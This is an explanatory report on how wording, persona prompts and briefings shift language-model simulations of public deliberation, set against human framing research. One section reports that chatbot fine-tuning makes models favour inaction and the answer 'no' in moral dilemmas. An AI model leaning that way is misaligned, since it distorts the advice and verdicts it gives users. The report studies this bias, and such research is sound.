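# Prompt and framing sensitivity of language-model simulations of human deliberation

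## What is being simulated, and where wording enters

Public deliberation is discussion in which people weigh information and arguments about a common question before giving a considered answer. In a citizens' assembly, a sample of the population meets, works through a contentious issue and makes recommendations. Low, Duys and colleagues (2026) point out in *HABERMOLT* that such assemblies are slow and expensive to convene and that only a small share of the population can sit in one. Since about 2023, researchers have tried to get round these limits with language models, the text-generating programs behind ChatGPT and similar products. In some projects, the models stand in for the citizens. In others, the citizens are real, and a model steers their discussion or drafts their joint conclusion. Both kinds of project produce a result that a reader may take for the view of a public, whether a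 single answer, a vote share or a group statement. This report calls that result a verdict.

Every simulated verdict depends on wording chosen before any participant answers. Pollsters have known for decades that people respond to wording too, so a verdict that changes with the wording is little evidence of a flaw in the simulation. It is harder to tell whether language models magnify the human response or react to wording in ways that people do not.

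### How a model answers as a person

A language model computes how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a given text. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. To simulate a survey answer from, say, a 62-year-old shopkeeper in Busan, a researcher writes a description of her (the persona prompt), adds the question and lets the model continue the text. A model given such a prompt is a simulated participant. Researchers call polling simulated participants instead of people "silicon sampling", a term that *Before You Poll with LLMs* (Wali and Tayyab, 2026) also uses.

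The model retains nothing about the shopkeeper between requests. Her answers can reflect what she said a minute ago, or what a neighbour replied, only if someone adds that to the text as well. Everything else about her comes from the text or from the model's training, so whoever writes the text has an influence over her that no interviewer has over a living respondent.

Persona prompts vary a good deal in content. Wali and Tayyab list 13 attributes for each participant, including party, income, housing and marital status. The prompts in *Teaching Values to Machines* (2026) describe the values a person holds. Other researchers write a short biography.

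### One policy question in three arrangements

In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, for example, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) asked 640 simulated Koreans a question from a 2025 Korean national survey: should the country protect its environment through stronger penalties and law enforcement, or first through voluntary efforts by citizens and firms?

The simplest arrangement is one simulated respondent answering alone. The designer first words *the question*, choosing, for example, between "protect the environment" and "cut pollution", and then sets *the answer options and their order*. Jang and colleagues reduced each survey item to two contrasting positions without letters or numbers, offered no neutral answer and shuffled the order, because earlier studies had found that models react to labels, order and scales. Each of these decisions is defensible, but leaving out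 a neutral answer means that a respondent who would have ticked "both equally" has to choose a side.

Wording also enters through the *persona prompt*. Jang and colleagues tried four versions: no description, a statement that the respondent is a Korean citizen, a list of four demographic attributes, and a full narrative profile. On the same penalties question, 18% of GPT-6-sol's answers favoured penalties with no description and 43% did with the full profile, compared with 54% in the human survey.

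A designer who wants a considered answer rather than a first reaction adds *a briefing text*. Wali and Tayyab borrow the sequence of deliberative polling, in which a sample of citizens answers the same questionnaire before and after receiving balanced information and discussing it. They poll the model before and after a briefing and subtract the first answer from the second to get the belief shift. For the penalties question, whoever writes the briefing would have to decide which compliance figures to include, whether to put costs before benefits, and what counts as balance. Wali and Tayyab never show the model its earlier answer, because the human participants did not see theirs. The "before" and "after" answers therefore come from two separate requests, one without the briefing and one with it, so the belief shift does not measure a change of mind.

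A simulation can also have several participants debate the question. In the protocol of Jang and colleagues, six participants share a "room", three who start in favour of penalties and three who start in favour of voluntary efforts. For three rounds, they take turns receiving the whole transcript so far and adding a contribution. They vote privately before the first round and after every round, and the votes never enter the transcript. The designer still faces all the wording choices that a single respondent involves, and must also describe the task of speaking (persuade the others, answer them, or look for agreement) and decide whether to remind each participant of the side on which it began. Some simulations might add a facilitator, which needs *facilitator's instructions*. Jang and colleagues instead use a fixed rule, under which each participant contributes once per round in random order.

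A simulated discussion also contains wording that no designer chose. If one participant writes that penalties will ruin small workshops, for example, that phrase becomes part of the prompt for everyone who speaks later. A slight difference in an opening turn can therefore affect every later turn.

With an AI mediator, the participants are people. Low and colleagues treat this as a separate line of research from simulation, which involves no human participants and is mostly used to test hypotheses or explore counterfactuals. The best-known mediator is the Habermas Machine, a system that drafts consensus statements for human groups. Participants bring their own views, so there is no persona prompt, but the wording of the question and any briefing still matters. If the mediator guides the discussion, its instructions matter too, because a mediator told to draw out people who have said little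 will run a different meeting from one told to move the group towards agreement. The *drafting instruction* then affects how the group's views are reported. Suppose the group splits four to two in favour of penalties. A model told to write whatever most members could accept may propose "a balanced mix of measures" and leave out the split, while one told to set out agreement and disagreement would include the two dissenters' view. Unlike the people a simulation is meant to represent, the members can read the draft and object to it.

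HABERMOLT, a public platform built by Low and colleagues, sits between simulation and mediation. An AI agent interviews a real user, keeps written notes on the user's views, and then takes part in discussions while the user is away. The user can later inspect and correct what it wrote. Wording also enters through the interview, which seems to matter. Low and colleagues measured how alike the opinions within a discussion were, on a scale where 1 means the same direction of meaning. Opinions that the agents wrote from their notes alone averaged 0.745, and opinions that followed an interview on the topic averaged 0.649. Only 33 opinions followed such an interview, and they came from users who had chosen to engage with the topic, so differences between users may explain part of the gap. Such differences are unlikely to explain why, in one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions written without an interview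 opened with the same four words, "Technical safety governance is", although almost all the agents had substantial notes to work from.

### Equivalence framing and emphasis framing

Suppose the briefing on the penalties question includes a trial of voluntary emissions limits. The result could be written as "90 of every 100 firms kept to the limit" or as "10 of every 100 firms broke the limit". This is equivalence framing, where the wording changes but the options and outcomes stay the same. Emphasis framing stresses one consideration over another. For example, one briefing might open with the cost of inspections for small workshops and another with asthma among children near factories, and both may be accurate.

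A change of verdict is plainly an error only under equivalence framing. Someone who accepts the voluntary scheme on hearing that 90 firms complied, but rejects it on hearing that 10 did not, has judged the same scheme differently on the same facts. The two answers cannot both be right by that person's own standards, and an observer can see this without knowing which policy is better. Under emphasis framing, an observer cannot tell from the change alone whether the person made a mistake. A reader who moves towards penalties after the passage on asthma may have learned something new, recalled something that deserved weight all along, or focused on a familiar point and neglected the rest. To call the change a mistake, a critic would have to know what the reader knew beforehand and how much the point ought to count, and people disagree about how much it ought to count when the policy is contested.

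Equivalent descriptions can still suggest different things in conversation. An official who chooses to mention the 10 firms that broke the limit may be hinting that 10 is a lot, and a listener can reasonably take the hint. Swapping the order of two answers, or relabelling them from A and B to 1 and 2, gives much less reason to respond differently.

Whether a simulation should reproduce framing effects also depends on its purpose. If real Koreans become more supportive of penalties when they hear about the 10 offenders, a simulated public that ignores the difference in wording will mispredict them, even if its responses look sensible. A forecaster should therefore want the simulation to reproduce the human mistake to the same degree, while an agency seeking sound advice from the same system should want it to avoid the mistake. Calling a model "too sensitive" to framing has no clear meaning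 until someone specifies which of these purposes it is supposed to serve.

### Why repeated runs come first

The program that runs a language model usually picks each word partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness there is. At zero, the program always picks the most likely next word, and at higher values it picks less likely words more often. The same prompt can therefore produce different answers, so researchers need to know how much the answers vary under one prompt before they can attribute a difference between two framings to the framing itself.

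Let V(F₁) be the verdict under one framing and V(F₂) the verdict under another. The raw difference is V(F₂) − V(F₁). The baseline is the spread of differences between pairs of runs that both use F₁. Only the part of the raw difference beyond this spread counts as a framing effect. For example, 54 of 100 simulated answers might favour penalties under one wording and 46 of 100 under another. If each answer were an independent coin toss, the difference between two batches of 100 from the same wording would have a standard deviation of about 7 percentage points, so a gap of 8 is unremarkable. With 10,000 answers in each batch, the standard deviation falls to about 0.7 points, and the same gap would be well beyond chance.

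Jang and colleagues measured a baseline of this kind by giving their simulated participants the survey twice, with no discussion in between. With GPT-6-sol, 16% of the answers changed, and across the six models in the study the share ranged from 5 to 30%. The shuffled order of the two positions may account for some of these changes. The changes went in both directions and largely cancelled out, so the rooms stayed close to their even split. The baseline therefore depends on what a study counts. Researchers testing a new briefing with GPT-6-sol would need to see more than 16% of participants switch sides to show an effect, but if they measured the change in the room's vote share in the same data, their baseline would be near zero.

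Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between runs, but a synonym or a moved comma might still change the answer. A careful designer therefore also needs a set of trivial rewordings to compare with the framing of interest.

### Public consultation and idealized deliberation

The effects of wording have practical consequences if governments use simulated publics to inform policy. Wali and Tayyab describe a government agency that is considering a new tax and, instead of convening citizen panels, gives balanced arguments to 10,000 simulated people and measures how their opinions shift. They add that researchers have already proposed simulated deliberation for democratic consultation. Because a run costs little, an official could try a dozen briefings in an afternoon and publish the most convenient result, which would be impossible with citizens' assemblies. Jang and colleagues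 conclude from their tests that such simulations may be better suited to identifying arguments than to replacing a real public.

Some proposals in AI theory would give simulated deliberation far more authority, because they define good values as whatever idealized people would conclude. Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should begin from what humanity would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", so far as those wishes agree. Christiano (2012), in *A formalization of indirect normativity*, offered a more precise specification, though he did not think it adequately solved the problem of controlling AI. His shorter post, *Formalizing value extrapolation*, describes the idea as emulating a human being, placing the emulation in a hypothetical environment with powerful resources, and adopting whatever values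 it eventually decides on. Neither scheme is a persona prompt, and nobody can carry out either today. But both need a starting definition, and whoever writes it may influence the result. Yudkowsky conceded that the programmers choose the starting point. He wrote that different satisfactory definitions might all converge on one endpoint or might settle into different ones, each self-consistent, and he hoped that the process could rewrite its own rules and so outgrow the programmers' mistakes. A reader of Christiano's post raised a similar worry, that the emulated person's first decisions about the environment could shape all the later ones. *On the limits of idealized values* counts indeterminacy among the general problems with letting an idealized self set the standard of value. Experiments on present-day language models cannot show whether an ideal process would converge, but verdicts that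 depend on a phrase give some reason not to assume that it would.

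## How framing and briefing affect people, and how to compare a simulator with them

Judging whether a simulated public overreacts to wording requires comparing it with people, whose reactions vary widely. In the most famous framing experiment, changing the wording shifted the share of people choosing one option by 50 percentage points. In a large experiment with political arguments, opinions moved by about two to six points on a 100-point scale. People also tend to respond less to a frame after they have seen a competing one. A simulator can therefore match the average human effect but still react strongly in cases where people barely react.

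### Lives saved and lives lost

The 50-point effect comes from a classroom questionnaire. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. One group of 152 chose between a programme that would save 200 people for certain and a gamble with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody, and 72% chose the certain programme. A second group of 155 chose between the same options described in terms of deaths. Under the certain programme 400 people would die, and under the gamble there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that 600 would. In this group, 22% chose the certain programme.

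Saving 200 of 600 people means that 400 die, so this is equivalence framing, and the second group received no new facts. Tversky and Kahneman found the same reversal among university faculty and physicians.

Their explanation, prospect theory, is that people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further life counts for a little less than the one before. Saving 200 people then feels like more than a third of saving 600, which favours the certain programme. Similarly, 400 deaths feel like more than two-thirds of 600 deaths, which favours the gamble. Kühberger (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Risky-Choice Framing Effects*, gives the value function that Tversky and Kahneman published in 1992, in which a gain of x is worth x^0.88 and a loss of x is worth −2.25 × x^0.88. If we apply it to lives and leave out the theory's adjustment of probabilities, saving 200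 people is worth about 106 and a one-in-three chance of saving 600 about 93. The certain loss of 400 is worth about −439 and the two-in-three chance of losing 600 about −418, so the preference reverses when the outcomes are worded as deaths. The factor of 2.25, which makes losses weigh more than gains, doesn't contribute to the reversal because it multiplies both losing options.

Taken literally, the theory implies that everyone picks the certain programme in the first wording and the gamble in the second. Real respondents are less uniform, and Kühberger criticises the theory for having no account of error to explain why. If every simulated participant followed prospect theory exactly, the framing effect would be 100 percentage points, double what Tversky and Kahneman found.

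The original experiment also does not show which individuals would have switched, because each student saw only one wording. A researcher can give each simulated participant both wordings in separate requests and count how many switch. The human data include no such count, so a fair comparison has to use the share of people who chose each option under each wording.

### How typical is a 50-point effect?

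Later experiments have mostly found smaller effects. Kühberger cites a 1999 meta-analysis (a statistical pooling of studies) in which he and colleagues combined more than 40 studies of problems like this one. On average, 63% of people chose the certain gain and 41% the certain loss, a difference of 22 points. In 2022 DeKay and colleagues varied the stakes, the probabilities, the layout and the order of the options, and changed what was at stake from human lives to money, animals and crops. The effect persisted under almost all of these changes and averaged about 26 points.

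The conclusion can depend on which human benchmark is used. A simulator with a 50-point framing effect matches the 1981 students, but its effect is about twice the later averages. The later averages are the better benchmark unless the simulation is meant to represent the 1981 students.

To compare studies that use different scales, psychologists often divide the difference between two groups by the standard deviation of the answers to get Cohen's d. Cohen's h is a similar measure for percentages. Kühberger's first meta-analysis, in 1998, covered about 30,000 participants and found an average risky-choice framing effect of 0.31. Steiger and Kühberger repeated and extended it in 2018, corrected for journals' tendency to publish only positive results, and found an average of 0.52, with averages between 0.16 and 0.91 depending on the features of the task. In a survey of more than 100,000 people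 in 49 countries, the effect for the disease problem itself was 0.61. By the same measure, the original result of 72% against 22% is about 1.05.

Positive and negative wordings also affect moral judgments. McDonald (2021) pooled 146 experiments with 49,564 participants and found an average effect of 0.50 when each person saw only one of the wordings, though there were signs of publication bias. Some other equivalence effects are much weaker. In the studies that Kühberger reviews, messages that stress the benefits of doing something and messages that stress the harms of not doing it differ in persuasiveness by only about 0.10. In a meta-analysis of food labelling, wording strongly affected people's opinions of a product (0.82) but had almost no effect on their intentions (0.05). Testing a simulator only on the disease problem therefore covers one of the strongest human effects and none of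 the weak ones.

Some small changes to the task remove the framing effect in people. In a 2001 experiment that Kühberger describes, Druckman expanded the description of the programme with the certain outcome to "200 people will be saved and 400 people will die", and the effect disappeared. Tversky and Kahneman asked 150 people to make two choices together: one between a sure gain of $240 and a 25% chance of winning $1,000, and the other between a sure loss of $750 and a 75% chance of losing $1,000. Most people (73%) picked the sure gain and the risky loss, which combine to give a 25% chance of winning $240 and a 75% chance of losing $760. The opposite pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750, so it is $10 better in either case, but only 3% chose it. When Tversky and Kahneman showed another 86 people the combined amounts and chances, all of them chose the better pair.

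Experimenters who made people deliberate also found somewhat smaller framing effects. Personal traits make less difference. Kühberger finds no consistent link between thinking style and susceptibility to framing, and at best small differences by age. On this evidence, describing a persona as analytical in the prompt should not make a simulated participant much less susceptible to framing. If it does, the model is probably reproducing a common belief about analytical people.

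### Small effects of political arguments

Political arguments seldom come in two logically equal versions. Most framing in politics is emphasis framing, and Hopkins and Mummolo (2017), in *Assessing the Breadth of Framing Effects*, use a simple formula to describe it. An attitude A is a weighted sum of considerations:

A = c₁w₁ + c₂w₂ + … + cₙwₙ

Each c is how good or bad the person finds one aspect of the issue, and each w is how much that aspect counts at the moment of answering. Suppose a reader rates penalties for polluters at +4 for children's health and −4 for their cost to small workshops. With weights of 0.5 each, her attitude is 0. If a briefing opens with asthma and the weights become 0.6 and 0.4, her attitude rises to 0.8, although she has learned nothing and still dislikes the cost as much as before. In this scheme, emphasis framing changes the weights, while persuasion adds a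 new consideration or changes how good or bad an old one seems. Hopkins and Mummolo acknowledge that a single argument can do both.

In December 2011, Hopkins and Mummolo ran an online experiment with 3,318 American adults, using four short arguments attributed to an unnamed US senator. Two of the arguments, on terrorism and crime, called for preventive action against violence. The other two, on health care and economic stimulus, appealed to distrust of the federal government's competence. The terrorism text was written to be familiar, so that it would mostly change how much weight people gave to things they already believed. A quarter of the respondents read no argument and gave their views on federal spending in five areas. The others read one argument, answered two of the spending questions, read a second argument and answered the remaining three. Answers ran from 0 to 100, with higher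 numbers closer to the position the argument favoured.

The table shows how far each argument moved readers, compared with people who had read nothing. Standard errors, which indicate how far an estimate could be off by chance, are in brackets.

| Argument about | Shift on the same issue | Shift on the most similar issue |
|---|---|---|
| Terrorism | 3.99 (1.17) | Crime: 0.36 (1.11) |
| Crime | 1.68 (1.12) | Terrorism: 2.97 (1.16) |
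| Health care | 2.22 (1.23) | Stimulus: 2.71 (1.38) |
| Stimulus | 5.5 (1.39) | Health care: 0.81 (1.23) |

The largest shift, on stimulus spending, is only about a sixth of the standard deviation in the group that read nothing. The shifts on crime and health care are about half that size in the same units and hard to tell from zero. The conditions favoured a shift, since respondents read an argument on a prominent issue, said whether they found it convincing and in many cases answered straight afterwards. But they already held views on these issues and had probably heard the senator's arguments before. People given the disease problem had no settled view, which may be why its framing changes their answers so much more.

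The effects were also narrow. An argument sometimes moved opinion on the most similar issue, as the crime argument did for terrorism, but none clearly changed attitudes to poverty spending, where the largest shift was 1.2 points. Hopkins and Mummolo take this as evidence against the explanation that the arguments simply reminded people of their party, because such a reminder should have moved opinion on many partisan issues at once.

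The same reasoning can be used to check a language model. All four arguments were typical of conservative politicians, so a simulated respondent that read the senator's text on terrorism might take it as a cue about the kind of conversation and become more conservative about health care and poverty too. Its average shift on terrorism could still match the human figure. Only its answers to the unrelated questions would show that the model had responded to a cue that people had largely ignored.

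### When people meet the other side

Outside experiments, people often hear a frame together with its rival, or talk to someone who has. Druckman and Nelson (2003), in *Framing and Deliberation*, tested how conversation changes the effect of an emphasis frame. Participants read an article that presented a proposed US campaign finance law either as a matter of free speech or as a way to limit special interests. Some then discussed the law in small groups, where either everyone had read the same version or the two versions were mixed. Conversation eliminated the framing effect in the mixed groups but left it in place in the others.

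*Political Preference Formation* (Druckman, 2004) tested equivalence framing with tasks that included the disease problem. Some participants saw only one wording, while others also saw the opposite wording or discussed the problem in a group. The framing effect shrank sharply, and often vanished, when people saw the opposite wording or talked with others who had read it. Discussion reduced the effect less in groups where everyone had read the same wording.

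Sniderman and Theriault (2004), in *The Structure of Political Argument and the Logic of Issue Framing*, ran survey experiments without discussion among participants. The experiments, about spending on the poor and a rally by an extremist group, gave people one frame, the opposing frame or both. A single frame moved people's answers towards its side. People's answers followed their underlying values more closely when they had heard both frames than when they had heard only one.

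In all three studies, framing effects faded when people encountered a competing view, while discussion alone reduced them much less. When every participant in a simulated discussion has received the same wording, the group resembles Druckman and Nelson's unmixed groups, so a framing effect that persists is consistent with human behaviour. The simulator would depart from human behaviour if the effect persisted at full strength in a mixed group.

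Even in a mixed group, though, the benefit may come from thinking about the arguments rather than from the exchange. *Deliberation and Framing* (2018), a chapter in a handbook on deliberative democracy, examines when citizens can form preferences as good as those from a deliberative encounter. It focuses on "elaboration", the psychologists' term for effortful thinking about a message. Someone who reads both sides and thinks them through alone may gain much of what a participant in a discussion gains. An experiment that compares discussion only with a quick first answer cannot separate the effect of discussion from the effect of careful thought.

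### Deliberative polling and its briefing

The political scientist James Fishkin developed deliberative polling in the 1980s to find out what the public would think about an issue if people had the time and resources to consider it properly. As *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) describes the process, organizers first survey a random, representative sample on a set of policy proposals. They then give the participants educational materials carefully vetted for balance. The participants discuss the proposals in small, structured groups, question experts who disagree with one another, and answer the original questions again. The Deliberative Democracy Lab at Stanford has run more than 150 such polls. Four of its largest in the United States, three of them named America in One Room, had between 393 and 962 participants each.

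The balanced briefing gives people with different amounts of knowledge a common set of facts and introduces them to considerations from the other side before the discussion starts. In terms of the framing experiments, the organizers deliberately supply the competing frames and then mix people who disagree. Hewitt and colleagues cite earlier work in which participants measurably gained knowledge and often changed their views on balance. On complex policy questions, supporters of opposing parties also moved closer together.

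The belief shift in such a poll combines the effects of the reading, the discussion, the experts' answers and anything in the news between the two questionnaires. A control group that answers both questionnaires without taking part can rule out the news, but it cannot separate the other three effects. A simulated participant given only the briefing text goes through just one part of this process, so if its shift is smaller than the full human shift, the missing conversation may be the reason.

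Critics of the method can object that whoever writes the briefing sets the agenda. A briefing that is fair to the options it covers can still determine which options people think about. On the Korean penalties question, a briefing could give equal space to penalties and voluntary efforts but never mention a pollution tax. The number of sides is also a framing decision. *Beyond Debate*, a research brief from the American organization Public Agenda, starts from the hypothesis that groups have more productive conversations when an issue is presented as a range of approaches instead of a debate between two sides. If that is right, a two-sided briefing affects the discussion however fairly it treats each side.

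Practitioners respond mainly by having the materials vetted beforehand and letting participants question experts from opposing camps. Hewitt and colleagues defend this procedure by arguing that people need not agree on which way opinion ought to move, as long as they accept that the process that moved it was legitimate. This is a good answer to the charge that the materials are slanted, because an expert from the disadvantaged side can point out the slant. It is a weaker answer to the charge that they leave out options, because reviewers and experts may all take the same list of options for granted.

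A human poll has another safeguard, because a participant who knows about pollution taxes can bring them up over lunch. A simulated participant could also bring them up, since the model's training data covers pollution taxes, but it may keep to the options in its prompt. If so, whoever writes the briefing could have more influence over a simulated public than over a human one. Researchers could test this by leaving an obvious option out of the briefing and counting how often human and simulated participants raise it.

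### Magnified, or different in kind

These findings provide a baseline for judging whether a simulator magnifies human framing effects. For a single question, let H be the human effect and M the simulated effect, measured in the same units and with the same direction counted as positive. The effect may be the gap between two framings or the shift in belief after a briefing. The magnitude ratio is M/H. A ratio of 1 means the simulated effect is as large as the human one, 3 means it is three times as large, and a negative ratio means the simulated participants moved in the opposite direction.

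Magnification requires M and H to have the same sign on each item, apart from differences that chance could explain, and their ratio to stay roughly the same across items, so one large ratio is not enough to establish it. The simulated effect must also become stronger or weaker under the same conditions as the human effect. A simulator that fails any of these requirements differs from people in kind, in the sense that it responds to something other than what moves them, or responds to the same thing differently.

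The following numbers are invented. They give shifts on a seven-point scale for people and for two simulators, X and Y.

| | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People (H) | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| Simulator X (M) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| M/H for X | 5 | 5 | 5 | |
| Simulator Y (M) | 0.50 | −0.20 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| M/H for Y | 10 | −2 | 2.7 | |

Dividing X's shifts by 5 recovers the human result on every item, while no constant does this for Y, even though Y's mean shift of 0.23 is much closer to the human 0.10 than X's 0.50 is. The best single multiplier for Y by least squares is about 1.86, and dividing by it gives 0.27, −0.11 and 0.22. The first shift is still more than five times too large, and the second still has the wrong sign. Y's mean is closer to the human mean because a large error in one direction partly cancels errors in the other.

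Correlation can mislead too. Imagine a simulator Z that always adds 0.30 to the human shift, so that human shifts of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.15 become 0.35, 0.40 and 0.45. Z's shifts correlate perfectly with the human ones, but the ratios between them are 7, 4 and 3. The researcher can correct Z by subtracting 0.30, which suggests that any briefing shifts the model's answers by about that much, regardless of content. This fault differs from magnification and would be most visible with a briefing that doesn't shift people's answers.

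X has met only two of the requirements so far. Suppose that on item 2 discussion in mixed groups reduces the human shift from 0.10 to 0.02, much as it reduced framing effects in Druckman and Nelson's experiment. If X magnifies human shifts fivefold, its own shift should fall from 0.50 to about 0.10. If it stays at 0.50, the ratio rises to 25, and the correction that worked for people reading alone would fail for a discussion, because dividing by 5 predicts a human shift of 0.10 instead of 0.02. A researcher should also estimate the constant on one set of items and check it on others, because a constant fitted to three items may hold only for those three.

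Comparisons with human results should also cover the spread of opinion, not only the average shift. Hewitt and colleagues had 4,088 Americans each talk with one of six models (GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1). Three quarters discussed the 65 proposals from the four deliberative polls, and the rest, the control group, chatted about travel. Although the participants were real people, their results can be compared with the polls in the same way as a simulation's. Across proposals, the average change after a policy conversation was associated with the change in the original poll, while the average change in the control group was not. But the standard deviation of answers on a scale from 0 to 10 fell by 0.13 in the polls and rose by about 0.1 after the policy conversations, though the rise did not differ significantly from that in the control group.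 The gap between Democrats and Republicans narrowed by 0.31 in the polls and hardly changed after the conversations. A simulated poll could likewise reproduce the average change on every proposal and miss that people had moved closer together.

The ratio is least trustworthy when people barely respond, because H is then close to zero and dividing by it can produce almost any number. Hopkins and Mummolo's terrorism argument moved opinion on crime spending by 0.36 points with a standard error of 1.11, so the data are compatible with any true effect between about −1.8 and 2.5. If a simulator returned a shift of 2 points, the ratio would be 5.6, which would suggest strong magnification. But if the true human effect is 2.5, the ratio is only 0.8, and if it is −1.8, the simulator has the wrong sign. More simulated answers would not help, because the uncertainty is in the human estimate. The difference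 M − H is more informative to report here. It is 1.64 points, with an uncertainty of at least 2.2 points either way, so this experiment cannot show whether the simulator differs from people on that question.

Even their clearest result gives only a rough ratio of simulated to human shift. For the stimulus argument, the human shift of 5.5 has a 95% confidence interval from about 2.8 to 8.2. A simulated shift of 11 would be twice the human estimate, but the true ratio could plausibly be anything from 1.3 to 4. Ratios that vary across a handful of items may just reflect noise in the human data. Only a large spread or a clear change of sign shows that a simulator differs in kind from people.

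Very large human effects also cause a problem, because they limit how far a simulator can exaggerate them. In the disease problem, 72% of people chose the certain programme under one framing and 22% under the other, a difference of 50 points. A simulator's effect cannot exceed 100 points, so the ratio of its effect to the human effect cannot exceed 2. A simulator that multiplied small human effects by 5 would look more moderate on this problem only because it had reached the end of the scale. The best test items have human effects that are clearly above zero but leave the simulator room to overshoot.

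## Experiments that reword one question to a model

The simplest way to test a simulator is to ask a model a question, then ask it again in a separate request with only the wording or the order changed. With no briefing and no other speaker, any difference beyond run-to-run variation comes from that change. Several of these experiments had no human participants to compare with the model.

### Inaction and the answer "no"

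Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, asked models either to advise on realistic dilemmas or to answer as a person would. In the first of their four studies, they also gave the same 22 dilemmas to a representative sample of 285 Americans. Dolan (2025), in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice*, counts 13 moral dilemmas, such as whether to allow medically assisted suicide, and nine collective action problems, such as whether to save water in a drought. The models were GPT-4-turbo, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.1-Instruct, and newer models have since replaced all four.

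In the moral dilemmas, the models usually endorsed doing nothing, and they did so more than the participants did. People also tend to prefer letting harm happen over causing it by acting, which psychologists call omission bias. In the collective action problems, the models were more altruistic than people, but they seem to have favored inaction there too. According to 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No*, people chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required action, but they chose it 99.25% of the time on average when it meant leaving things as they were.

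A preference for inaction is easy to confuse with a preference for the word "no", because most questions ask whether to do something. If someone is on an important call when their roommate has a serious problem, "no" means staying in answer to "Do you leave the call?" but leaving in answer to "Do you stay on the call?" Suppose a model chooses leaving in 20% of its answers to the "leave" question and 50% of its answers to the "stay" question. The average, 35%, shows how far it favours leaving, and the 30-point difference shows how far it favours "no". A researcher who asked only the "leave" question would report 80% support for staying and could not tell how much of that came from the model's preference for "no".

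Cheung and colleagues separated the two preferences in a preregistered study with 474 participants (the preprint, *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, gives 490). Most of the models leaned towards "no" (the preprint names GPT-4o as an exception), so rephrasing the question could flip their decision. People showed no such bias. Both results held in a further study, in which 491 participants and the models answered everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit posts. 404 Media reports that the difference between the phrasings on those dilemmas averaged 4.6 percentage points for people and between 9.8 and 33.7 for the four models.

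The models seem to have magnified the human omission bias, since they showed the same bias more strongly. The altruism figures suggest that the ratio of model bias to human bias varied across dilemmas. People made no distinction between acting and not acting in the altruism dilemmas, so there was no human effect to magnify.

The lean towards "no" looks more like a difference in kind than a magnified human bias. Cheung and colleagues found no systematic lean in people, so the model-to-human ratios of 2.1 to 7.3 in the Reddit figures mean little, because the human effect is near zero. In surveys, people are better known for acquiescence, the opposite tendency to agree with whatever the question proposes. *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) reports the reverse in models, which leaned towards "no" whether it meant disagreement or agreement. In English, replacing neutral A and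 B options with "yes" and "no" raised the number of answers equivalent to "no" by 31% to 203%, depending on the model.

### Fine-tuning as a source

In their fourth study, Cheung and colleagues compared three versions of Llama 3.1. The first had only been trained to continue text from a very large collection of writing. The second had also been fine-tuned, or trained further, towards what its developer and users regard as good chatbot behaviour. The third, Centaur, had been fine-tuned on data from psychology experiments. Dolan reports that only the chatbot version showed strong omission and yes–no biases.

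Because the three versions share an underlying model, this is good evidence that chatbot fine-tuning is a source of both biases, though it comes from one model family. It also suggests that the word "amplified" in the paper's title may not fit. If the model had learned omission bias from human writing and then exaggerated it, the version trained only on that writing should show a fair amount of the bias. That version shows no strong bias, which suggests that training the model to be a cautious assistant created most of the omission bias, and that people happen to lean the same way. Such a simulator could match the direction of people's bias on every moral dilemma for largely unrelated reasons.

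### What a yes–no question mixes together

The lean towards "no" may combine several biases, because a model that answers "no" chooses a particular word, usually chooses the option printed second, and rejects what the question proposes. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) varied these separately by changing whether the question asked about approving or opposing, which answer came first, and which labels stood for the answers. It tested ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families on twenty moral dilemmas, in 1.35 million trials.

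The largest apparent yes–no biases came almost entirely from word and position. By contrast, flipping the question hardly changed the overall answers of several of the newest models, so they would have passed an ordinary flipped-question test. The fuller design revealed that they were pulled towards one verdict, by up to 0.42 on Huang's measure, whatever label stood for it. The ordinary test can miss this when, for example, a pull towards approving cancels a pull towards the word "no". A model that looks steady in one format may therefore be unsteady in another.

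Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that changing "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" altered models' moral judgments. They concluded that earlier claims about those judgments, including claims about how well they match people's, do not hold up.

One way to avoid such problems is to drop the fixed options. Huang also let the models state their decisions in ordinary prose and had separate models convert the prose into verdicts. Converters from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the cases that both scored. The resulting positions correlated well (median 0.87) with a graded scale that involved no yes-or-no answer. A simulation that collects written contributions could easily adopt this method.

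### Two wordings of a vote

Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, reported a much larger effect. They put an imaginary life-or-death vote to 82 models from 11 families, 20 times in each of two wordings. The models chose option B in 4.3% of responses to one wording and 68.8% of responses to the other.

The personal wording begins with the premise that every living human must choose A or B. Anyone who picks A survives, but "you" die if you pick B and fewer than 50% of people do the same. In the group wording, if more than 50% choose A, those who chose B die, and if more than 50% choose B, everyone survives. Wang and Zhang call the two wordings logically equivalent and support this with a table of possible outcomes.

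The wordings differ slightly on a tie. If exactly half choose B, the personal wording implies that they live, while the group wording covers only majorities and leaves the outcome open. This hardly matters in a vote among billions. Wang and Zhang use a table to check whether the person choosing survives, and the wordings match on that point if the reader fills in what each leaves unstated. A more serious difference is that the personal wording covers only your own death, so a reader has to infer that other B voters would die too. The group wording makes this explicit and adds that a majority for B saves everyone.

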